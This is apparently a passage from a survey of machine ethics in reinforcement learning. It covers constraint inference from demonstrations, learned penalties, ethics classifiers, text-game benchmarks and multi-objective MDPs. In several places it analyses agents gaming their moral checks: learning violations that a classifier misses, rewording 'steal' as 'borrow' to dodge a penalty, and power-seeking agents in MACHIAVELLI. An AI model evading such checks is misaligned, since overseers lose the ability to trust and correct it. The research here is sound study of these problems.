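The last column equals $-\ln(1-p)$, which doesn't depend on the number of couriers. Scobee and Sastry chose the divergence for this reason, so that one threshold would suit data sets of any size. At the threshold of 0.1 used in their main examples, the procedure accepts any ban that the data don't contradict and that removes more than 9.5% of the predicted probability. It would therefore ban a route worth 1 unit less, even though there is an 18% chance that ten free couriers would all avoid it. If the data contained only one courier, who took route A, it would ban both of the others. The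 threshold excludes bans that remove little probability, but only further demonstrations can protect against a small sample, by including someone who uses a route that is in fact allowed.

Scobee and Sastry inferred hidden constraints from demonstrations in a simulated 9 by 9 grid, where agents obeyed the constraints and earned more for shorter paths. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions fitted the data closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the procedure found constraints on states, an action and a feature. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which agents would rarely have done anyway because the goal was to the right.

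Another experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The task reward came from applying ordinary IRL to walks across the same space without the obstacle. The procedure then detected an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were clear.

### Constraints for larger problems

Scobee and Sastry's method has to list every state, and its formula is exact only when each action has one possible outcome in a given state. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended it to uncertain outcomes. To avoid listing every state, Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of bans with a neural network that scores each action in each state between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). They named the problem of inferring prohibitions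 from demonstrations inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL).

Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first trains an agent to earn as much task reward as it can while almost entirely avoiding what the network currently forbids. It then compares the agent's trajectories with the expert's, raising the scores of steps the expert takes and lowering the scores of steps only the agent takes. An extra term in the objective pulls all scores towards 1, so the network forbids as little as possible.

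One test was a racetrack where the agent earns 3 points for each visit to a golden tile. The agent is meant to drive laps, but without constraints it steps back and forth on one tile. The other tests used simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Ant, whose states have 18 and 113 dimensions. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, so Anwar and colleagues made all positions with $x < -3$ off limits. ICRL and an adapted imitation-learning method matched the expert in all three tests, while a simple classifier trained to tell expert trajectories from unconstrained ones did much worse.

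Anwar and colleagues applied the constraints each method had learned from Ant to two other robots, an Ant with two disabled legs and a small robot that had to drive in circles. Only ICRL's constraints allowed the new robots to reach expert level. With the other two sets, the robots broke no rules but received less reward than robots trained without constraints, which suggests that those sets forbade too much. The imitation-learning method had behaved well on the original task, so this error did not show there. The true rule was just a single boundary line, and for the circling robot Anwar and colleagues retrained the networks on position alone.

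### Learning the size of the penalty

A hard ban on speeding can't represent a driver who speeds only in an emergency. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses soft constraints, each with its own learned penalty. It models the demonstrator's reward as the known task reward minus a weighted sum of features, and learns the weights as penalties. The algorithm predicts behaviour under its current penalties, then raises the penalty on any feature that appears more often in its predictions than in the demonstrations and lowers it on any that appears less often. The learned penalties are on the same scale as the task reward, so a planner can subtract them directly.

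Tests of the method used random 9 by 9 grids. The penalty was 4 for a straight move, about 5.7 for a diagonal move and 50 for breaking a constraint, and the reward for reaching the goal was 10. One action in ten failed and became a random move. With 100 demonstrations, the method rarely missed a constraint and almost never inferred one that didn't exist. In a comparison on a single grid with hard constraints, it also produced fewer false constraints than Scobee and Sastry's method when demonstrations were few.

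However, every constraint in these experiments had the same penalty, so they don't test whether the method can tell a grave violation from a minor one. In the medicine example, if one customer in a hundred steals and $\beta = 1$, the best-fitting penalty is $8 + \ln 99$, or about 12.6. At $\beta = 2$, the same rate of theft implies a penalty of 10.3. If nobody steals, the fit keeps improving as the penalty grows, so the data set no upper limit on it. The example suggests that estimating the size of a penalty requires demonstrators who sometimes break the rule, and enough choices between permitted options to show how consistently they pursue reward.

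Glazier and colleagues then used a psychological model of decision-making to combine a policy for the task with a policy for the learned penalties. In the model, attention switches randomly between the two policies, and preferences build up until one action is chosen. Over 100 random grids, this method produced shorter paths and fewer violations than averaging the two policies' action probabilities. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy rather than people, so the experiments do not show whether people would make similar trade-offs.

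### Pac-Man learns to leave the ghosts alone

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, also kept separate policies for the task and the constraint. In their version of Pac-Man, the player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches him and 1 for every step. After he eats a capsule, the ghosts are briefly "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each. Noothigattu and colleagues set a norm against eating ghosts and conveyed it only through demonstrations.

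They made 100 demonstrations by training a player with an added penalty of 1,000 per ghost, then replacing 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. Unlike the constraint-inference methods, theirs did not hold the task reward fixed. It used ordinary IRL to learn four weights, for dots, winning, ghosts eaten and losing:

$$\tfrac{1}{1000}\,[\,2.84,\ 55.07,\ -970.59,\ -234.34\,]$$

These weights correctly penalise eating a ghost, but the penalty is too large. It is equivalent to 342 dots, whereas the penalty used to train the demonstrator was worth 100. The error did little harm here because either penalty is enough to deter the player from eating ghosts.

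| Policy | Average score over 100 games | Upper bound on score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game's own reward | 1,675.86 | 2,170 | many |
| Trained on the learned reward | 1,268.52 | 1,370 | 0.03 |

The orchestrator was a contextual bandit, a learning algorithm that picks one of several options according to the circumstances. It then chose between the two policies at every step. A setting between 0 and 1 determined how much weight the learned reward had relative to the game's reward. At 0.215 and below, the player ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 he ate almost none. The medicine robot's penalty had the same kind of threshold.

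At moderate settings, the orchestrator used the constrained policy whenever a ghost was scared and the score-maximising policy otherwise. Noothigattu and colleagues kept the two policies separate so that an observer could see which was in control at any moment. The orchestrator's only information about the game was the distance to the nearest scared ghost, so the designers had already identified the circumstance that mattered. Knoks and Slavkovik caution against calling the constrained policy the "ethical" one. Its reward also includes eating dots and winning, so it is a policy for playing Pac-Man without eating ghosts.

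### Learning without committing violations

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews ICRL methods for uncertain environments, limited demonstrations and multiple agents. Much of the newest work tries to reduce what learning requires. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) notes that ICRL usually needs extensive trial and error, during which the agent may commit the violations it should be learning to avoid. It adds that few methods guarantee that the learned constraint is accurate. ICSDICE, the leading method that learns only from existing records, still needs records from policies that may have broken the constraint.

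Zhang and colleagues use only safe demonstrations. Their algorithm first learns from these how the system responds to actions. It then favours constraints that would make each demonstration locally optimal, meaning that they rule out any small change that would have earned the expert more reward. Finally, it generates behaviour close to the demonstrations that would have earned more reward, and treats it as examples of violations. Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulated control tasks, their method produces more accurate constraints and safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed records.

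Other recent methods address different weaknesses. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, include an estimate of each state's safety in the Q-values, to balance caution against reward. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) needs fewer demonstrations because it chooses which to obtain next. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints on the order of events, which can't be expressed as bans on single states or actions.

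Methods for inferring prohibitions are still usually tested on simulated robots that must stay within a physical limit. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) comes closer to ordinary human conduct with two highway environments based on traffic datasets. But social rules, such as those for queuing at a pharmacy, involve expectations and excuses that physical boundaries do not.

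### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even unlimited demonstrations of one task may not identify the rule behind them. Suppose no customer in the demonstrations steals from the pharmacy. Customers may be under an absolute ban on theft, they may feel guilt worth 20 points, or they may feel no guilt but expect a fine of 20. With $\beta = 1$, a customer who faces a penalty of 20 steals about 6 times in a million, so there is a 94% chance that 10,000 such customers include no thief. No sample size can distinguish guilt from the fine, because both lead to exactly the same behaviour.

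Researchers call this a problem of identifiability. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. ICRL algorithms therefore generally assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. If the assumed reward is wrong, the inferred constraints can be wrong too. For example, if the reward counts a pedestrian's steps but ignores wet feet, the method will infer a rule against wading through fountains, even if people avoid them only to stay dry.

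Constraints also make the reward harder to recover. In a standard form of IRL without constraints, the demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to potential-based shaping, a kind of added reward that never changes which policy is optimal. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this no longer holds when a constraint restricts the demonstrator. In its example, the demonstrator chooses between two actions but may take one of them at most three-quarters of the time, and is already at that limit. Raising the reward for that action doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour, so an observer can't infer from it how strongly the demonstrator wants to take the action.

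A correctly inferred constraint may also have nothing to do with ethics. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The speed limit keeps a particular car to at most 100 km/h, and its engine keeps it to at most 4 m/s². Their method treats the two limits alike, but an agent with a better engine could safely ignore only the limit on acceleration.

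### What further data can settle

Demonstrations of other tasks help most when the inferred bans are too broad. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. A learner that sees only one task may forbid every part of the kitchen that the demonstrator had no reason to visit. The paper's method looks for one constraint that explains the behaviour of demonstrators with different, known rewards. If somebody making toast opens a drawer that the person washing up never touched, the drawer can't be off limits. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) has since adopted the approach.

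Other tasks can also reveal a prohibition that the original task never tested. If ten couriers would each lose 3 units by taking route C, their avoiding it is little evidence that it is closed. But if ten florists would each gain 3 units by taking it and none does, the chance of that happening on an open route is about 4 in 10¹¹. Applying this result to couriers assumes that the same rule covers both groups. If florists may use a route that is closed to couriers, pooling their records will hide the couriers' rule.

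Kim and colleagues prove that a constraint can be identified exactly from as many distinct optimal policies as there are pairs of states and actions, if the constraint limits every policy and none is a mixture of the others. A 9 by 9 grid with eight moves would need 648 policies. They regard exact recovery as a "red herring" in realistic problems and prove a more modest result for a single task. With enough training, their method finds a constraint under which an agent earns at least as much as the expert, while its excess violations of the true constraint approach zero. That is enough for an agent that will do the same task, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour on a new task that creates new incentives to violate the constraint.

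To tell whether people avoid wading through a fountain because of a norm or because they dislike wet feet, examples with varied stakes are more informative than examples with varied tasks. If people wade through to save ten minutes but not ten seconds, they are weighing the time saved against some reason to stay out, and the point at which they change their minds shows how strong that reason is. If they refuse in every recorded example, either the reason outweighs all the stakes in those examples or there is an absolute ban. Even when the strength of the reason is known, it could be guilt, discomfort or fear of a fine.

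Examples of violations can be harmful or useful, depending on whether they are labelled. Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to obey the rules. If one customer in a thousand steals and the theft is unlabelled, the method cannot infer a ban on theft, because the ban would give that customer's trajectory a probability of zero. Methods that use soft constraints can still infer a penalty, which they estimate from the rate of theft. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) treats demonstrations as safe examples and compares them with high-reward trajectories that contain both safe and unsafe states, in order to train a classifier to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Like the violations that Zhang and colleagues generate, these trajectories are suspect because they earn more reward than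 the expert did, so a mistake in the assumed reward can make innocent behaviour look like a violation.

A labelled violation doesn't depend on that assumption. It can show that an action, such as the diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's procedure missed, is wrong even if no demonstrator had anything to gain by it. But the label covers only one case, so a record marked "theft" doesn't show whether taking the medicine would also be wrong if the pharmacist had collapsed and a customer needed it to save her.

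## Can an agent learn what to penalise from labelled cases and text?

A learner can work out when taking the medicine would be acceptable from a set of labelled cases with varied circumstances, but not from a single record marked "theft". If experts condemn the theft when the thief wants to save time and approve it when the pharmacist is dying, the learner can infer which circumstance changed the verdict. Machine-ethics researchers built such systems about a decade before they began to put ethics into reward functions.

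### A principle from four medical dilemmas

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises a health worker when a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that a stronger duty can override it. The philosopher W. D. Ross, who drew up a well-known list of such duties, relied on intuition to settle conflicts between them. Anderson and colleagues wanted a program to learn how to settle them from cases on which ethicists agree.

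Anderson and colleagues' first program, Jeremy, scored each action by multiplying a pleasure score between −2 and 2 by its likelihood for each person affected, then adding the results. It recommended the action with the largest total. They rejected this as a complete theory because such totals can justify killing one person to save five.

For MedEthEx, an ethicist scored both actions, trying again and accepting the refusal, on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program learned from four cases. The numbers below show how far each duty favours trying again.

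| Treatment and reason for refusal | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic; long-standing religious beliefs | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| Drug that only eases symptoms; false rumours about its safety | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that adds a few months; patient denies having cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Safe surgery for a facial growth; apparent depression | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

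The learning method was inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. Here a correct example was a pair of actions in the right order of preference, and an incorrect example was the same pair reversed. The program found four rules, each of which sets minimums for the three differences. One action is preferable to another if it satisfies any of the rules. For this dilemma, the rules amount to the principle that the worker should challenge a refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a major benefit.

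Four examples were enough because the dilemma is small. Harm and benefit each have three possible levels and autonomy has two, which makes 18 cases. The learned rules recommend accepting the refusal in 11 of them and trying again in 7.

The rules are less reliable beyond those 18 cases. One rule ranks an action above the alternative even if the action scores 1 lower on harm, 3 lower on benefit and 1 lower on autonomy. Another rule would then rank the alternative higher, so the program would rank each action above the other. This conflict can't arise among the 18 cases, but it could in another dilemma with the same duties. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the first rule generalises somewhat speculatively from its training case, and they intended to revise the rules whenever a counterexample appeared.

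### Can penalties express the same principle?

A penalised reward adds up separate charges, and Anderson and colleagues thought that fixed weights on the duties were too simple to capture how they interact. A short calculation, which is not theirs, supports this for the scale they used. Let $w_h$, $w_b$ and $w_a$ be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires

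$$3w_a > 4(w_h + w_b)$$

while challenging the refusal of chemotherapy requires

$$2w_a < 2(w_h + w_b)$$

No positive weights fit both cases, because the weight on autonomy would have to be more than four-thirds of the sum of the other two weights and also less than that sum.

The problem is the scale, which scores a fully autonomous refusal only slightly higher than any other. Suppose instead that trying again loses 13 points if the refusal is fully autonomous and 3 points if it isn't. Trying again also gains 2 points for each unit in the harm column and 1 for each unit in the benefit column. The total is then positive in exactly the 7 cases where the learned principle recommends trying again. A sum of penalties can therefore express the principle, as long as the cases determine the penalty for each level of violation.

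An agent in an MDP would also have to score its own actions. MedEthEx leaves the scoring to the user, who answers questions about the case. Answering them is much of the difficulty, particularly when the user must judge whether a frightened or misinformed patient has decided freely. Abel and colleagues object that someone has to prescribe the duties in advance and present each dilemma in a suitable form, and that the system is not part of a general process of learning and decision-making. Later work has kept to advising. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, uses machine learning to advise on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions.

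### Jack, Jill and the balance of the cases

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, tried to do without duties. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who rejects general moral principles, had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without them. Guarini trained a small network to classify cases as permissible or impermissible. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports 22 training cases, such as "Jack kills Jill, innocent lives are saved" (permissible) and "Jack kills Jill, Jack makes lots of money" (impermissible). The network classified 38 further cases fairly well, but it could not produce a principle or a reason for its verdicts.

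The network could become biased against men or women if Jack and Jill did not appear in matching training cases. Suppose that Jill kills only for money in the training cases, while Jack sometimes kills to save lives. Jill's name then predicts the label "impermissible", so the network may be more likely to give her act that label even when she kills to save someone. An agent that took its penalties from this network would penalise the same act more heavily when Jill performed it.

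Guarini usually included each case twice, with the names swapped the second time. This works for names because the designer already knows that they shouldn't matter. But it doesn't protect against an irrelevant detail that nobody has thought to swap, such as the time of day in a set of recorded thefts.

A network's classification of a case may not match how it represents the case internally. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, examined how a later version of the network, with 24 hidden units, represented 326 training and test cases. In one case, Jill kills Jack to escape a burden that someone has imposed on her, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. (Guarini meant this to resemble an abortion after rape, as seen by someone who considers such an abortion wrong.) The network had learned to classify the case as impermissible,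 but by a statistical measure of distance, its internal representation of the case was closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones.

According to Guarini, Jill's reasons for killing counted in her favour but the killing outweighed them. The network still output "impermissible", as it did for killing someone for money. A penalty based only on the output would treat the two killings alike, even though the network had partly separated them.

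### From a verdict to a penalty

A designer can use a classifier in two main ways in an agent that maximises reward. One is to replace the hand-written indicator $v(s,a)$ in the penalised reward with the classifier's verdict $\hat v(s,a)$, which is 1 if the classifier judges action $a$ unacceptable in state $s$ and 0 otherwise.

The other way is to leave the reward alone and use the verdict when the agent chooses an action. In a simple version of this method, the agent takes the action with the largest value of

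$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) - \lambda\,\hat v(s,a)$$

where $Q_{\text{task}}$ is the expected return from the task reward alone. This is a form of policy shaping, and it lets a designer replace the classifier without retraining the agent.

The two methods can lead to different behaviour because only a penalty in the reward passes back through the Bellman equation to earlier decisions. Suppose the medicine robot has learned its values from the task reward alone, and the designer then deducts 12 from the value of stealing. At the entrance, walking to the shelf still has a value of 16 and queuing has a value of 8, so the robot walks to the shelf. There, taking the medicine has a value of 17 − 12 = 5. Going back to the entrance has a value of 15, because that value was learned without the penalty and still includes the reward for returning to the shelf and stealing. The robot therefore keeps walking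 between the shelf and the entrance forever. With the same penalty in the reward, it joins the queue at once.

This calculation assumes that the values stay fixed and the robot never acts at random. If the robot keeps learning with SARSA while the shaping is applied, its values come to reflect what it actually does at the shelf, and it learns to queue.

### Good and bad behaviour in a comic strip

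Labelled stories can supply many more examples than a panel of ethicists. *Goofus & Gallant* is an educational comic strip about two boys: Goofus, who always behaves badly, and Gallant, who behaves well. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used the strip to train classifiers that predict whether a described action is normative, meaning that it conforms to society's expectations. The strip supplies the labels, because anything Goofus does is an example of bad behaviour. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) described the dataset, which *Highlights* magazine had allowed its creators to release.

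The classifiers reached up to 90% accuracy on the strip and, without further training, reached 83% and 85% on two other collections of text. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) then used such a classifier to guide agents in three text-based worlds. They call it a normative prior because it gives the agent expectations about good behaviour before it starts the task. Unlike demonstrations, the strip contains explicit examples of what not to do, and nobody has to record them again for each new task.

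The three worlds set the task against the norm in different ways:

- In *Playground World*, the agent collects its sports gear, attends a team meeting and goes out to play. It can also help its teammates or interrupt them, but the task requires neither.
- In *Superhero World*, it has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber is quicker than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender.
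- In *Clerk World*, the agent's efficiency at its job competes with socially considerate behaviour.

*Superhero World* has the same structure as the pharmacy errand. It also tests transfer, since the comic strip had no bank robberies or superpowers.

Al Nahian and colleagues compared several ways of combining the classifier with the task reward. They report that policy shaping balanced the two better than adding the rewards. The classifier's scores and the task rewards were on different scales, and the sum was hard to tune. Agents trained on the sum could favour one goal at the expense of the other, or settle on a compromise in which they neither behaved well nor finished the task. With policy shaping, agents took more normative and altruistic actions than agents trained on the task reward alone.

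Using the classifier's scores as penalties poses another problem, because the scores measure confidence that an action is wrong rather than how serious the wrong is. A classifier trained on a children's comic might assign a 99% probability that interrupting a teammate is wrong and only an 80% probability that shooting a robber is wrong. A penalty proportional to these scores would be larger for the interruption.

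The strip also mixes morals with manners, and its standards are those of Western society when the comics appeared. Vishwanath and colleagues raise a related concern about systems that learn norms from people. Some published examples, such as a robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes, seem closer to learning preferences than norms.

### Twenty-five games with an artificial conscience

Al Nahian and colleagues built small worlds around particular conflicts. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) labelled 25 text adventures from Infocom, a 1980s games company. The games contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking every morally significant event. The labels therefore cover whatever an agent might do, including actions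 that few players would try.

Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft is a 2 and attempted theft is a 1. An action counts as immoral if it is bad in some respect, even if other considerations could justify it. For example, taking medicine to save a dying pharmacist would still get the label for theft.

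The games' own rewards were a poor guide to ethical conduct. In one game, the player earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard. In another, the penalty for torture is the same as for ruffling leaves. Hendrycks and colleagues also examined human experts' walkthroughs, which take a direct route to the maximum score, and found that 17.2% of the rewarded actions in them were immoral.

They used the labels only for testing. They steered the agents with a language model trained on ETHICS, a separate dataset of moral judgements about short scenarios. This "artificial conscience" scored the agent's possible actions, and policy shaping made the agent less likely to take those with high immorality scores. The underlying agent used one language model to propose text commands and Q-learning to choose among them.

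Hendrycks and colleagues measured moral behaviour by adding up the severity of an agent's immoral actions over an episode. The conscience significantly reduced this total, and agents progressed about as far in the games as they did without it. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, because the classifier had learned from everyday scenarios, not from the games.

It is less clear that a stronger agent could behave well without losing points. Text-game agents of the time usually got stuck after a few scenes. To show them more of each game, Hendrycks and colleagues started them at five points along the walkthrough, which increased the number of distinct moral situations that a baseline agent met by 240%. But an agent that soon gets stuck has few opportunities to earn points by behaving badly. The walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral actions, so an agent capable of finishing the games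 would probably have to give up some points to avoid acting immorally.

It is also hard to compare agents that make different amounts of progress. Suppose one agent completes 10% of a game with an immorality total of 5, while another completes 2% with a total of 2. The second has the lower total, but the first does less harm per percentage point of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore report both measures. Both still add up severity scores that only rank acts, so three attempted thefts count as much as one murder. That may be tolerable in a rough measure of behaviour, but a designer who used the same scores as penalties would be telling the agent to commit one murder rather than four attempted thefts.

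### Steering agents after training

Later work switched to MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of choose-your-own-adventure games in which agents can seek power, harm others or break ethical rules to reach their goals. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* tests its method of adjusting a trained agent's action probabilities on these games. The method uses separate classifiers for power, disutility (harm to people's wellbeing) and ethical violations. Each classifier takes the scene and the available actions as input and predicts whether an action has that attribute.

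The classifiers were trained on one set of games and tested on another. Their average accuracy was 88.8% (standard deviation 6.5 points), and their average recall was 89.6% (standard deviation 8.0 points). Recall is the share of actions with an attribute that a classifier detects, so the classifiers missed about one in ten such actions. They can therefore recognise many of the same problems in new stories, though these stories come from the same benchmark, with the same format and labelling system.

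An agent trained on the classifier's penalties could learn to commit violations that the classifier misses, because these would earn more reward than the ones it detects. Steering an agent after training avoids this incentive. But the agent's original training did not include the steering, so it may still head for a scene where every option that earns reward is a violation, much as the medicine robot kept returning to the shelf.

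### Judging the description of an action

All these text classifiers label a description of an action, so two descriptions of the same action can get different labels. Al Nahian and colleagues worried that their own wording would influence the results, so they recruited 50 people online to describe the actions in their worlds and used three of these descriptions for each action. Their example for "eat carrot" in a grocery store was "He ate the carrot but it was gross."

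*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* tested how sensitive classifiers can be to wording. The classifiers, trained on a collection of short situations called Moral Stories, were initially 99.8% accurate. Small edits that changed the correct verdict, some only three to five words long, reduced accuracy to as little as 51%, compared with 50% for random guessing if the two verdicts were equally common. Adding wording that suggested a particular verdict reduced accuracy to 77%, while pairing a situation with a misleading social norm reduced it only to 98.8%.

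High accuracy on ordinary test examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses the relevant facts. At the pharmacy, "took the medicine after paying" and "took the medicine without paying" differ by one word. A classifier that misses this difference would either let the robot steal or penalise every purchase. A badly written list of violations can produce the same two errors.

In a text game, the agent's command also describes its action. If the game accepts both "steal the lamp" and "borrow the lamp" for the same action, an agent trained with the penalty could learn to use the second phrase and take the lamp anyway. To prevent this, the designer can have the classifier judge a description that the agent doesn't write and that includes the action's consequences.

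### Moral rewards for language models

A language model can also be the agent whose behaviour needs correcting. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated games where a moral norm conflicted with the player's self-interest. Even when the game had an explicit moral context, the models often failed to act morally, particularly when acting morally meant giving something up.

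Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi applied such penalties to language models in 2024, using the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, they might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, that player might get 4 and the other 0. With these scores, defecting earns a player 1 point more whatever the other does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

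The researchers designed several moral rewards, including one based on deontology, which judges actions by rules, and one based on utilitarianism, which judges them by their total benefit. The deontological reward penalises the model for defecting against a partner who has cooperated. Suppose the designer adds this penalty to the points in the example above and considers one round at a time. A penalty greater than 1 makes cooperation the better reply to a partner who cooperated in the previous round. If the partner defected, no penalty applies and defecting remains better.

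The agent behaves differently under a utilitarian reward that adds both players' points. Cooperating raises the total by 2 whatever the partner does, so the agent cooperates even with someone who always defects. Whether others can exploit the agent therefore depends on which moral reward it is given, and we can't tell which reward is right from the labels "cooperate" and "defect".

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a sequential version of the game. It defines a self-interested player and a morally motivated one by their utility functions, calculates the best strategy for each, and trains GPT-4o on the answers. The moral preference affects which answers go into the training data, so the model doesn't have to discover a penalty by trial and error. This avoids the exploration problems that left Li and colleagues' agents waiting, but the problem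 must be small enough for the researchers to calculate the correct behaviour.

The evidence that such training carries over to other situations is limited. *MoralReason* (2025) acknowledges that the models trained by Tennant and colleagues applied their moral framework to similar games, but argues that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to show that the models learned anything more general. It also criticises both fine-tuning studies for training the models' decisions without regard to the reasoning behind them, and proposes applying reinforcement learning to the reasoning as well.

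A language model can also judge other models. An early example used the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier to fine-tune GPT-2, which then produced less text describing bad behaviour. Dubey and colleagues used a general language model as a judge without training it on labelled cases, but it made mistakes with the sleeping babies, so even a judge with broad knowledge probably needs to be tested in the agent's own environment. A designer could test it with pairs of cases that differ in one morally relevant detail, such as whether the robot has paid, and check that the penalty changes when it should.

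## How has the Markov decision process been extended to represent ethics?

After an ethicist or a classifier has judged an action, the designer has to record the judgement in the model. An ordinary MDP can record it only in the reward, which combines the ethical penalty and the task reward into a single number. If theft carries a penalty of 12, the medicine robot gets a return of 4 for stealing, the same as for queuing honestly for 16 steps. A designer who sees only the 4 can't tell whether the robot was slow or dishonest, which norm it broke, or what it gained by breaking it.

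Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that the choice of a utility function builds in ethical and social values implicitly, and that designers need to make those values explicit. Their own method is to state an agent's obligations in a formal logic. Another method is to use a multi-objective MDP, in which the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. With separate entries for theft and queue-jumping, the robot's plans look like this:

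| Plan | Task | Theft | Queue-jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue and pay | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Push in and pay | 14 | 0 | −1 |
| Take without paying | 16 | −1 | 0 |
| Decline the errand | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stealing gains 8 points more than queuing and paying, and pushing in gains 6 more. Declining the errand is never the best choice, since queuing does better on the task and equally well on both norms. Each of the other three plans is better than its rivals in some column and worse in another, so choosing among them requires a rule for trading off or ranking the objectives.

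Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, suggest that a list of rewards, one for each objective, suits virtue ethics because each reward can represent one virtue. They also warn that the search for good policies grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

### Where ethical information can go

Researchers have added ethics to several parts of the model:

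- **Extra rewards.** The reward list has one or more ethical entries beside the task reward.
- **Values on transitions.** A transition is a move from one state to another by a particular action, so the same action can receive different verdicts depending on its outcome.
- **Labels on states.** Each state carries facts, such as "holding unpaid medicine", and the norms refer to those facts.
- **Conditions on whole policies.** Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, leave the task model as it is and accept only policies that satisfy a moral principle.
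- **Hidden variables.** Abel and colleagues' true ethical utility is a fact that the agent can't observe and has to infer.

A model can also include several ethical theories at once. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), each theory assigns a score to every action in every state, and each could discount the future differently. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) propose a Multi-Moral MDP because theories need different descriptions of the same situation. Utilitarianism measures amounts, deontology analyses duties, and virtue ethics emphasises character.

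### Separate rewards for norms and praise

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define an ethical multi-objective MDP as

$$\langle S,\ A,\ (R_0, R_N, R_E),\ T\rangle$$

where the three rewards are the ones that their combined reward adds up: $R_0$ for the task, $R_N$ for violations (never positive) and $R_E$ for praiseworthy acts (never negative). They call $R_N$ the normative reward and $R_E$ the evaluative reward. A policy $\pi$ therefore has three expected returns, $V_0^\pi$, $V_N^\pi$ and $V_E^\pi$.

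The split between norms and praise comes from moral philosophy. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) explains that the main ethical theories developed with three categories of action: obligatory, forbidden and permitted. Philosophers in the last century debated a fourth, supererogatory actions, which are good but go beyond duty, such as acts of charity. A normative reward can't represent this category, because someone who gives nothing to charity has broken no norm and scores the same 0 as someone who gives a lot.

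In the 2022 version, the normative reward is −1 for each norm that an action violates, whether the agent does something forbidden or fails to do something obligatory. The evaluative reward is 0 unless the designer has marked the action as praiseworthy, so the designer needs to score only a small part of the model.

Keeping the two rewards separate also stops good deeds from hiding violations. If the medicine robot steals (−10) and uses the time it saves to help three customers with their bags (+5 each), its combined ethical score is 5, which is higher than the 0 of a robot that queues and helps nobody. Separate scores of −10 and 15 still show the theft.

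A policy is ethical if it has the best possible value on both ethical rewards:

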